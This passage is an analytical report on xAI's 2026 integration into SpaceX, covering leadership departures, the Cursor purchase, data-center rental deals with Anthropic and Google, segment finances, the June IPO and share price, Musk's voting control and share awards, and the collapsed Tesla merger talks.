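The forecast could still come true, but SpaceX doesn't expect its first AI satellites before 2028, which leaves little time to cut their cost. Burke thinks the economics of reusable rockets could improve unexpectedly fast, possibly within two years, but SpaceX would still have to build cheap satellites. Deutsche Bank assumes rapid progress on both and still expects computing in orbit to cost more than on the ground in 2029.

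## xAI inside SpaceX, February to December 2026

In the ten months after the merger, the last of xAI's founders other than Musk left, the company changed its name twice, and its main business became renting out data centers. The AI segment's revenue from July to September 2026 was nine times that of a year earlier. Probably about half of it came from Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude is one of Grok's main competitors. Spending on chips and buildings rose by more in dollars than revenue did, and SpaceX now has to fund that spending.

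### New managers and new names

Some of the 11 researchers who founded xAI with Musk had left before the merger, including Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, who left in August 2025. The departures sped up in February 2026, when xAI reorganized into four development teams and laid off some of its staff. Guodong Zhang, who led xAI's work on images, and Zihang Dai left in early March, while SpaceX and Tesla were auditing the company. Ross Nordeen, the last of the 11, left later that month.

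The departures began before the merger, but the merger may have made leaving easier. It turned the founders' xAI shares into stock in a company that was about to go public, and staff could take cash for some of their shares. Musk was also openly unhappy with what the founders had built and wanted to rebuild xAI from the foundations.

In April xAI's chief financial officer, Anthony Armstrong, left, and Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president in charge of Starlink, became xAI's president. Nicolls had made his career in satellites, which is unusual for the president of an AI laboratory. The choice looks more natural given that xAI was becoming a business that mainly builds and runs expensive equipment.

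Musk announced in May that xAI would stop being a separate company and that Grok and X would form SpaceX's AI division. The division took the name SpaceXAI in July. In October President Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and within days Musk renamed the company SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. It is still a separate legal entity in Nevada.

It is hard to tell how much the loss of the founders damaged xAI's research. SiliconANGLE reported that the company released Grok 4.5, its largest model, in July, so it could still finish a big project four months after Nordeen left. But large models take many months to prepare and train, and some of the work on Grok 4.5 may have been done while founders were still there.

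### Cursor and Grok's standing

xAI's largest addition was Cursor, a program in which software developers write code with the help of AI models. On 21 April SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion later in the year. If it decided not to, it would pay $10 billion for work the two companies were doing together. Buying Cursor therefore cost $50 billion more than walking away. SpaceX chose to buy on 16 June, four days after its stock-market listing, and completed the purchase on 14 August.

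SpaceX paid entirely in class A stock, so the purchase used almost no cash but slightly reduced existing shareholders' stakes in the company. Its shares had sold for $135 in the June offering and were trading at around $116 in early August, according to the broker XTB. At those prices, $60 billion is 440 million to 520 million shares. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter lists 13.6 billion shares in mid-October, so the payment was 3% to 4% of that total.

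Cursor gave xAI a product that many programmers already used and paid for, which Grok had struggled to become. Michael Truell, a founder of Cursor, is now xAI's chief product officer. But part of Cursor's appeal depends on xAI's rivals, because customers can choose among models from several developers. OpenAI announced in August that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, accusing Musk's companies of breaking contracts. It lifted the restriction on 2 December.

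One of OpenAI's complaints concerned distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. In April, Musk had testified in his court case against OpenAI that xAI "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok. He argued that AI companies generally do this to one another. Even so, the testimony makes Grok weaker evidence of what xAI's researchers could achieve on their own.

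*SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters report carried by KSL in October, described Grok as overshadowed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those three companies still had the strongest public models in early December. Grok reaches a very large audience through X, and SpaceX attributes part of the AI segment's growth to Grok's wider adoption. But far more of the segment's revenue now comes from computing capacity that other companies use to run their own models.

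### The rental contracts

Anthropic signed the first big contract in May, agreeing to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the original Colossus data center, or nearly $45 billion over three years. That $15 billion a year is almost as much as SpaceX's rocket and Starlink businesses took in during 2025.

Google also agreed in June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power from October 2026 to June 2029, which would total about $30 billion. Popa (2026), in *Musk says Google wants to rent more computing power from SpaceX*, reports that the contract covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips, along with processors, memory and other parts. Reflection AI, an American startup that develops open models, has a contract worth $6.3 billion.

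These totals may overstate the revenue SpaceX can count on. The contracts with Anthropic and Google alone total about $75 billion, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales. Companies normally exclude from such a figure any revenue that a customer can avoid by canceling without a large penalty. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the customers can cancel long before 2029.

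Google described its contract as short-term "bridge" capacity while demand for its AI products exceeded what its own data centers could supply. That suggests it may leave once it has built enough capacity of its own. On 28 November, however, Musk wrote on X that "Google has expressed interest in renting more compute from us". He gave no amount or date, and Google has not publicly confirmed this. Google also owns shares in SpaceX, so it gains a little from SpaceX's success, and one of its executives sits on SpaceX's board.

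### Why rent to competitors?

An idle AI chip costs SpaceX nearly as much as a busy one, because most of the cost is the purchase price. Grok's revenue fell far short of paying for the data centers xAI had built. Because the company was adding newer chips at Colossus II, it could spare the original Colossus, where older chips were losing value every month.

The rent is also high. Google pays $920 million a month, or about $8,400 per chip, which is $100,000 a year. SpaceX's own spending gives a rough estimate of what such a chip costs to install. Through 2025, the AI segment's capital expenditure came to about $24 billion per gigawatt in place. In the first half of 2026, the segment spent $23.5 billion and added 0.6 gigawatts, or $39 billion per gigawatt, though part of this was for equipment that was not yet running. If Google's chips draw 1.9 kilowatts each, like those at Colossus II, they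 cost between $46,000 and $74,000 apiece to buy, house and power up.

At that price, Google's rent would cover the cost of the whole installation in less than nine months. The estimate leaves out wages, interest and electricity, though electricity costs only about $2,500 per chip per year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Renting Colossus to Anthropic still helps a rival, an effect that does not appear in the accounts. Anthropic can use the capacity to serve more customers and train better models, including coding models that compete with Grok and Cursor. If xAI had refused, Anthropic could have looked elsewhere, but chips and power were scarce in 2026, so it might have had to wait. xAI was in effect betting that the money would help it more than the capacity would help Anthropic.

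Renting out chips was a sensible bet for xAI because it did not have enough demand for Grok to earn more by using them all itself. A developer with the best model would want to keep every chip, because it could sell the model's answers for more than the rent.

### A valuable asset or a retreat?

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argues that the Anthropic contract proves xAI's data centers are valuable whatever happens to Grok. Another developer was willing to pay $15 billion a year for them, and the contract put idle capacity to use. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies he considers overvalued, sees the contract as a retreat to a business with lower profit margins.

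The two readings are compatible. Morningstar also points out that if Grok were SpaceX's main advantage, Anthropic would be the last company SpaceX would allow to rent the servers that train Grok. SpaceX had encouraged investors to expect it to do more than rent out servers. In its prospectus, it valued its potential markets at $28.5 trillion and attributed 93% of that to AI. Morningstar calculates that, excluding X's advertising, the AI segment brought in only 6.7% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025.

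Chanos's point about margins looks wrong for 2026, at least if Google's rent is typical. At that rent, SpaceX recovers its investment in nine months, which few businesses do. He may well be right about later years. The rent is high because customers cannot get enough chips, and it should fall when manufacturers catch up. Chips that SpaceX installed in 2026 will be about three years old when Google's contract ends. SpaceX will still have two or three years of depreciation left on them, and customers will be able to rent newer chips.

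The research firm Gartner expects that shortage to give way to a shortage of revenue. It estimates that data-center owners need $8.5 trillion through 2030 but that AI will bring in at most $3.6 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The analyst Craig Moffett argued similarly in October that the boom will last only if businesses outside the technology industry eventually pay for AI. Anthropic can pay SpaceX only as long as its own customers and investors supply the money. SpaceX does not disclose how much of its AI revenue comes from outside the technology industry, but its three known rental customers all develop AI models.

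Software built on a leading model can earn very high margins, but the developer has to keep spending to stay ahead, and xAI had not taken the lead. Rental income depends less than software income on Grok's success and much more on a few large customers, any of which could compete with xAI for chips and power once it builds enough data centers of its own.

### Revenue, losses and spending in 2026

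The AI segment's results changed completely between the first quarter and the third. The table gives them in billions of dollars.

| AI segment, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Operating result | −2.47 | −1.26 | Probably a profit |
| Capital expenditure | 7.72 | 15.8 | 16.44 |

In the first quarter, xAI was much the same as in 2025 but more expensive to run. SpaceX reported AI revenue of $818 million, about the same as the previous year's quarterly average, and spent more than nine times that amount on equipment and buildings. The whole group's cash fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion in three months, even though xAI collected $5.9 billion from the last of its Series E shares in January.

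The rental contracts changed this in the second quarter, when the new cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion, more than 60% of the segment's revenue. SpaceX's quarterly report attributes 19.5% of the whole company's revenue to one buyer, "Customer B". The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* takes this to be Anthropic. That is consistent with the figures, since 19.5% is about $1.5 billion, nearly all of the new cloud revenue. Two months at the full rate would have been $2.5 billion, so Anthropic probably paid less at first while its capacity was growing.

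The segment's result before depreciation, stock pay and one-off charges rose to $1.15 billion. It had also been positive in 2023 and 2024, when the segment consisted mostly of X, although Fortune (2026) called this the first time. The costs that this measure leaves out had grown to $2.4 billion in one quarter, almost twice the quarterly average for 2025, mostly because xAI owned many more chips. The segment therefore still had an operating loss.

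SpaceX doubled capital expenditure in its AI segment from the first quarter, without waiting for revenue to catch up. ICT Business reported the new total as $15.8 billion, which was 47.5% more than analysts had expected, according to *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026). Starlink was again the only part of the group to make an operating profit.

By the third quarter, the AI segment had become SpaceX's largest source of revenue. Advertising on X brought in $538 million, 7% of the segment's total. If Anthropic paid its full rate, it contributed $3.75 billion, about half of the segment's revenue and a quarter of SpaceX's. The remaining $3.3 billion or so would have come from subscriptions, Cursor, data licensing and other rental customers. Google's payments started in October and should add another $2.8 billion in the fourth quarter.

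*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported that SpaceX had an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter. Connectivity earned $2.37 billion of it, which leaves about $0.42 billion for AI and Space together. Space lost $0.54 billion in the second quarter, and Starship was still in testing. Unless Space suddenly made a profit, the AI segment must have made one, its first in the years for which SpaceX has published accounts.

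Net income was $4.4 billion, higher than operating profit, according to Wheatley (2026) in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*. Items outside SpaceX's normal operations, such as gains on investments or tax credits, must have added about $1.6 billion, so operating profit is a better guide to how its businesses were doing.

### Where the financial strain went

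The merger made xAI's existing debt cheaper when SpaceX refinanced most of it in March. In the second quarter, SpaceX issued its first senior notes, which are bonds whose holders get paid before shareholders and lower-ranking lenders if the company fails. These notes alone total $25 billion, more than the $22 billion that X and xAI owed at the end of 2025.

SpaceX could borrow on better terms than xAI had because holders of the new notes also have a claim on Starlink's earnings, while xAI's old lenders could collect only from xAI or X. If the AI business fails, Starlink will still have to service the debt. SpaceX's shareholders therefore now carry more of the risk for which xAI's lenders used to charge 12.5%.

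The merger also let xAI spend far more than it could have alone. The AI segment's capital expenditure reached $40 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $12.7 billion in all of 2025. Before the merger, X and xAI had enough money for about a year of spending at the 2025 rate. At the third-quarter 2026 rate, that money would have lasted about three months without the new rental income.

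In the third quarter the whole group earned $8.8 billion before depreciation, stock pay and one-off charges. Its capital expenditure was $19.6 billion, about 84% of which went to AI. That left a shortfall of $10.8 billion, or $3.6 billion a month, compared with $1.16 billion a month for X and xAI in 2025.

The merger eased xAI's financing by moving the financial strain to SpaceX, where it grew. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much the new data centers earn. At 2026 rents, SpaceX can recover the money it spends on them in nine months, so it should build as fast as it can. But if rents fall sharply before it finishes building, SpaceX will have borrowed heavily to buy chips at peak prices.

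The contracts also weaken the case that xAI needed SpaceX to survive. The Anthropic deal did not require a rocket company, and Colossus was already running when Musk announced the merger. With $15 billion a year from Anthropic, an independent xAI could probably have borrowed more cheaply than it did in 2025. It would first have had to get through the spring, and it could hardly have put $16 billion into data centers in a single quarter, but it might have survived by expanding more slowly.

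SpaceX chose to speed up its spending. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told analysts on 20 October that capital expenditure would reach $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). That would bring the total for the year to more than $80 billion, well above the roughly $70 billion analysts had expected. They forecast capital expenditure of $197 billion for 2028 and debt of $350 billion in 2029.

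At the end of September SpaceX had $51.3 billion in cash, not counting marketable securities, largely because of the notes and the June share sale. If all of Google's rent adds to earnings and nothing else changes, the fourth-quarter shortfall will be between $23 billion and $28 billion. The cash would cover about two quarterly shortfalls of that size.

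## SpaceX on the stock market, June to December 2026

SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June 2026. The company sold them at $135 each, which valued it at about $1.77 trillion. The shares rose by two-thirds in June, lost about half of their peak value by the end of July, and by early December were worth slightly less than the offer price. SpaceX's case to investors relied heavily on AI, and independent analysts were much less convinced by it than the banks that sold the shares.

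### The offering and the share price

Companies going public usually announce a price range, ask investors how many shares they want, and then choose a final price. SpaceX announced a price of $135 a share on 3 June, before its meetings with investors began, and kept to it. It offered 555.6 million shares, and its banks used an option to buy 83.3 million more. SpaceX raised $86 billion, or $85.7 billion after costs, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX, Tesla Shares Rise on Report of Possible Year-End Agreement* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that this beat the oil company Saudi Aramco's 2019 record.

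The $1.77 trillion valuation includes 1.3 billion shares that Musk has yet to earn. Without them, the company was worth $1.59 trillion at the offering price, which was still 85 times its 2025 revenue.

| Date | Share price | Compared with $135 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, first close | $161.00 | +19% |
| 16 June, highest close | $201.80 | +49% |
| 16 July, first close below $135 | $131.11 | −3% |
| 31 July, close | $108.37 | −20% |
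| 5 October, opening price | $159.00 | +18% |
| 27 November | $127.44 | −6% |
| 4 December, close | about $132 | −2% |

By the close of the first day, the buyers had gained $16.6 billion, which SpaceX might have raised itself by setting a higher price. Futurism reported that the share price briefly passed $225 the following week, which valued the company at almost $3 trillion. The price then fell by nearly 17% on 22 June, around the time SpaceX began selling the $25 billion of bonds it issued that month. Investors ordered more than three times as many bonds as SpaceX had first offered, at interest rates between 5.35% and 6.65%. Shareholders had less reason to welcome the sale, because bondholders are paid before them.

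On 15 July the stock traded below its $135 IPO price for the first time (Reuters, *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price for the first time*, 2026). It closed below that price the next day and lost another 5% on 17 July, after SpaceX called off a Starship launch (Redmond, *SpaceX postponed a crucial launch*). The company lost $772.8 billion of market value between June and July, a record according to Axios (*SpaceX is testing market gravity*, 2026). On 6 August the shares were 52% below their peak, based on figures in De Palmas (*SpaceX Stock Near All-Time Low as Investors Gauge Starlink's Funding Power*, 2026). The Miami Herald (2026) reported that investors were worried about SpaceX's spending plans and debt.

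The stock had recovered by 5 October, when it rose above $171 after the market closed. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Surges 7.6% After Hours, Adding ~$99 Billion in One Session* (2026) put the company's value that day at $1.3 trillion, but that figure seems to count only the class A shares. All the shares together were worth about $2.2 trillion at the opening price. By 27 November the price had dropped below $130 again (EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026)).

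### How much of the case rested on AI

SpaceX claimed in its prospectus to have identified the largest "total addressable market" in human history, at $28.5 trillion. A total addressable market is the amount all suppliers together could earn, normally in a year, if they reached every possible customer. If SpaceX's figure is annual, it equals roughly a quarter of the world's economic output, even though it excludes China and Russia.

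| Market | SpaceX's estimate, billions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | $22,700 | 80% |
| AI infrastructure | $2,400 | 8% |
| AI subscriptions for consumers | $760 | 3% |
| Digital advertising | $600 | 2% |
| Connectivity | $1,610 | 6% |
| Space | $370 | 1% |

The first four rows make up the AI market, which comes to $26.5 trillion, or 93% of the total. Some accounts give $25.6 trillion, or 90%, probably because someone swapped two digits.

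Selling AI applications to businesses made up four-fifths of the claimed market, but xAI was weak in that area. Cape Fear Advisors, an investment firm, estimated xAI's annual revenue from such sales at about $500 million, compared with $30 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI. The contracts that made xAI's revenue jump later in 2026 were in the much smaller infrastructure market.

The size of a market is also a poor predictor of what one company will earn in it. At their third-quarter 2026 rate, xAI and X would take in about $30 billion a year, or 0.1% of SpaceX's estimate of the AI market. SpaceX told investors not to give its estimates "undue weight".

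The banks that sold the shares expected revenue to grow rapidly. Goldman Sachs privately projected $474 billion in 2030, 25 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue, and Morgan Stanley projected $330 billion, 18 times the 2025 figure. In July, 17 of the 23 banks published price targets for the next 12 to 18 months, with a median of $225. The lowest target, $190, was 44% above the share price in early December, but the targets run until at least the summer of 2027.

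These banks had a conflict of interest, having earned about $500 million from the offering. The New York Times reported that Musk had also required them to buy subscriptions to Grok, and that some had agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars a year on them. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies stock-market listings, thought the targets were so similar because the banks had copied one another.

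### What independent analysts thought

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for his work on valuation, modeled SpaceX's rockets, Starlink and xAI separately. He valued the whole company at about $1.3 trillion, roughly a quarter less than the offering price implied. He did not think xAI could plausibly win a significant share of the $26 trillion AI market. But he did not predict that the stock would soon fall to his estimate, because he expected mood and momentum to drive its price.

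Damodaran's total is close to the $1.25 trillion reported in February. Someone who agreed with him could therefore think the merger valued the combined company sensibly and still refuse to pay $135 a share four months later.

Morningstar's analysts, Nicolas Owens and Suryansh Sharma, were much more pessimistic. They put SpaceX's fair value at $780 billion, less than the $1 trillion the merger had assigned to SpaceX without xAI. They saw no clear competitive advantage in xAI and called it a "material threat of value destruction", because SpaceX might invest heavily in it without earning a good return.

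Their most optimistic case was worth $1.97 trillion. It required a fully reusable Starship and commercially viable data centers in orbit, and they gave it a 7% chance. If the $780 billion is a weighted average of their scenarios, that case contributes $138 billion, and the others average about $690 billion. On that assumption, an investor would have to give the optimistic case an 84% chance for $1.77 trillion to be a fair price.

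The 7% is a judgment, because nobody has enough experience with orbital data centers to calculate the probability. But in June SpaceX had not yet reused Starship's upper stage or launched an AI satellite, so 84% would have been very hard to defend.

Cape Fear Advisors estimated that SpaceX's position in AI could support a value of $200 billion to $500 billion. This is more favorable to xAI than Morningstar's view, and the $250 billion SpaceX paid falls near the bottom of the range. Cape Fear saw SpaceX's best prospects in AI for defense.

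Supporters replied that the rental contracts with Anthropic and Google had proved the value of xAI's data centers. The two had together agreed to pay $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's revenue in 2025. Supporters also pointed to Starlink, which was already profitable and might grow from 10 million subscribers to nearly 17 million during 2026.

The results SpaceX published in October strengthened this reply, since AI had become its largest source of revenue. They were good evidence that other companies would pay for xAI's chips, though either side can end the Anthropic contract with 90 days' notice. The results gave no evidence that computing in orbit would be profitable or that Grok could win business customers, and much of the $28.5 trillion depends on Grok winning those customers.

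### What the share price can show about the February merger

SpaceX's stock price reflects the combined value of its rockets, Starlink, xAI and X, whereas the exchange ratio in February depended on the relative values of SpaceX and xAI. A price of $135 a share is compatible with xAI being worth $100 billion or $500 billion, so it can't show whether xAI's owners deserved a fifth of the combined company.

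The price also reflects later news. Anthropic signed its contract three months after the merger, and neither board could have counted on it in January. That contract could make an exchange that was generous to xAI's owners at the time look fair by December.

People who accepted SpaceX stock in February can take some comfort from its market price. Even at about $108 in the summer, a share was worth slightly more than the $105.32 used in the merger, and in early December it was worth 25% more than the merger price. But this comparison depends on a merger price that Musk's companies chose.

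The June prices are especially weak evidence because SpaceX sold less than 5% of its shares. Suppose 100 investors each want one share of a company, and they value it at $51, $52 and so on up to $150. If only five shares are for sale, the price can reach $146. If 50 are for sale, the price has to fall to $101 for all of them to sell, which is 31% lower even though no investor has changed their valuation of the company.

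Index funds, which buy every stock on a published list at any price, added to the demand. SpaceX asked for early entry to the Nasdaq-100 index as a condition of listing on Nasdaq, and in March the exchange changed its rules so that very large newcomers could join after 15 trading days instead of at least three months. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, expected index funds to need $30 billion to $50 billion of SpaceX stock, or a third to three-fifths of what the company sold. The S&P 500 kept its usual requirements, including a year of trading and a record of profits, so SpaceX could not join.

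Critics had predicted that these arrangements would push the price up and then let it collapse, and the stock did roughly that. It fell from $162 on 2 July to $131 two weeks later, around the time it was due to join the Nasdaq-100. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the bond sale and delayed Starship launch also gave investors reasons to sell. The direct cost to most savers was small, since someone with $50,000 in a fund covering the whole US market held about $57 of SpaceX stock.

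The December price is better evidence than the June price because many more shares could trade by then. Existing shareholders had agreed not to sell at first, and the agreements released their stock in stages. The first stage, after the second-quarter results, freed up to 911.5 million shares, more than SpaceX had sold in the offering. By early December, up to 4.5 billion shares, about a third of the company, were free to trade. Musk has to hold all of his shares for a year.

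### Musk's control after the listing

The public bought class A shares, while Musk owns almost 92% of the class B shares, which carry ten votes each. SpaceX calculated that he would have 82.4% of the votes after the offering. Excluding the shares he has yet to earn, he owns about 40% of the company's shares but would have 78% of the votes.

Class B shares turn into class A when their owner sells them to an outsider, so Musk's voting power will fall if he sells many. His control of the board is more durable, because class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors for as long as any class B shares exist. Other people held about 477 million class B shares, so Musk could keep slightly more than that number, sell the rest of his shares, and still choose most of the board while owning less than 4% of the company.

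Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, law professors who study this kind of ownership, argue that SpaceX's share structure gives Musk substantial value at the expense of public investors. A controller with a small stake bears little of the loss from a bad decision, and the other shareholders cannot replace him. At SpaceX, only a majority of the class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, so removing him would require his own vote.

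SpaceX is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having a majority of independent directors and independent committees for pay and nominations. It still needs an independent audit committee. Five of its eight directors count as independent, but SpaceX used the exemption to put Antonio Gracias, whose firm leases equipment to xAI, on the committee that oversees executives' pay.

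Shareholders have few ways to challenge decisions like the purchase of xAI. SpaceX's rules send disputes to a Texas court or to arbitration, ban class actions and remove the right to a jury. Lawsuits over a controller's unfair deal are usually derivative suits, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. At SpaceX, only shareholders who together own at least 3% of the company can bring one.

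At the offering price, 3% of the company cost about $53 billion. Valor, Gracias's firm, was one of the few investors known to have held that much. It had interests on both sides of the xAI merger and would be an unlikely plaintiff.

Putting a proposal to a shareholder vote is also hard. A shareholder must have owned at least $1 million of stock, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months. They must also ask holders of 67% of the votes for support. Shareholders other than Musk have about 18% of the votes, so none of them can meet that requirement without asking him.

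SpaceX's charter also gives up most claims to business opportunities its directors come across, except those offered to a director solely in their role at SpaceX. If Musk started another AI company, SpaceX's shareholders would therefore struggle to make the kind of claim Tesla's shareholders made over xAI.

SpaceX argues that its rules on lawsuits will mean Texas law is applied more consistently, but it acknowledges that courts might refuse to enforce some of them. Investors knew about all these rules before they bought. Some investors probably wanted Musk in charge, and Ross Gerber, who already owned SpaceX stock, attributed its high price to confidence in him. But index funds and former xAI shareholders did not choose the stock in the same way.

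### Musk's share awards

Musk received two large awards of class B stock in 2026. The first, a grant of a billion shares that depends on settling Mars, has 15 equal parts, each with its own market-value target, from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion. SpaceX's market value at the offering price met the first three targets, but Musk has earned none of these shares because the Mars condition has not been met.

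The second award, for 302 million shares, replaced Musk's earlier award from xAI, which had covered almost exactly the same number. It keeps the 12 valuation targets, which run from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion. It also adds a condition that SpaceX must complete data centers away from Earth that can deliver "100 terawatts of compute per year".

The wording could mean 100 terawatts in total or 100 terawatts of new capacity each year, because terawatts already measure a rate. One hundred terawatts is about 200 times the average output of all US power plants and a thousand times the annual rate in Musk's merger memo. Reaching it would take more than 800 million AI1 satellites.

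The exchange looks like a good financial deal for ordinary shareholders. Musk gave up 25 million shares that he had already earned, and he will probably wait a very long time for the new ones, if he ever gets them. At the early December price, the 302 million shares would be worth $40 billion. In return he got stock with ten votes a share instead of one, and he can use the votes now. The two awards together carry a fifth of the votes in SpaceX.

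The second award is harder to justify as an incentive. Nobody knows how to build data centers on that scale, so the award would hardly change what a manager working toward a first satellite in 2028 does. Musk's existing stake, worth about $630 billion in early December, already gives him a strong reason to make the company succeed.

### The talks with Tesla

In October 2026 Musk said merging SpaceX with Tesla would be a good idea. The two companies were already working together on chips and AI. By mid-November they were discussing who would own and oversee a combined company worth more than $3.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in EconoTimes' *Tesla-SpaceX Merger Talks Advance, December Announcement Possible* (2026). News reports described an all-stock deal, like SpaceX's purchase of xAI, that the companies might sign by the end of the year.

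The talks ended without a deal on 7 December. Both companies told the SEC that they could not agree on the price and other terms (Berkowitz, *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*, 2026). Each side's negotiating committee dissolved, according to Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026). Tesla's shares opened more than 12% lower that day and SpaceX's opened 2.6% lower, so investors seem to have expected a merger to benefit Tesla's owners more than SpaceX's.

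Neither company published an exchange ratio. The brokerage CLSA had modeled four SpaceX shares for each Tesla share, worth about a third more than Tesla's market price at the end of November. *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that investors and advisers thought Tesla's shareholders would want a premium of about 20%.

On 4 December SpaceX was worth about $1.79 trillion and Tesla about $1.62 trillion. In a merger at those prices, Tesla's owners would have received 47.5% of the combined company. A 20% premium for Tesla would have raised their share to 52% and moved about $155 billion from SpaceX's shareholders to Tesla's.

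In February, Musk stood to gain a little if SpaceX overpaid for xAI, because he owned a slightly larger share of xAI than of SpaceX. He would have lost money if SpaceX had overpaid for Tesla. He owns about 20% of Tesla and 40% of SpaceX, so for each extra dollar that SpaceX paid, he would have gained 20 cents and lost 40. He still had reasons to want the merger, including control of Tesla. He has only about a fifth of the votes there, and owning it through SpaceX could have given him much firmer control.

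Musk stayed out of the negotiations, saying, "because I'm a conflicted party, I can't actually be in the discussions." But he said publicly that he favored a deal, and EconoTimes reported that any agreement would have needed the approval of SpaceX's controlling shareholder, who is Musk. Tesla's shareholders would also have had a vote if the law or the stock exchange required one.

Musk had the same conflict when SpaceX bought xAI, but SpaceX has not reported forming a special committee for that merger. The deal closed four days after the first news of the talks. The Tesla committees negotiated for weeks, could check each company's value against its daily share price, and then turned down a merger that Musk wanted.

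This shows that directors of Musk's companies can refuse him a deal, which makes it harder to argue that a committee would have been a formality in February. It doesn't show that the price of xAI was wrong. The refusal may not be final. Berkowitz suggested that the announcement could be a negotiating move, and Dan Ives, an analyst long optimistic about Tesla, still saw a chance of a merger if SpaceX would value Tesla at more than $475 a share.
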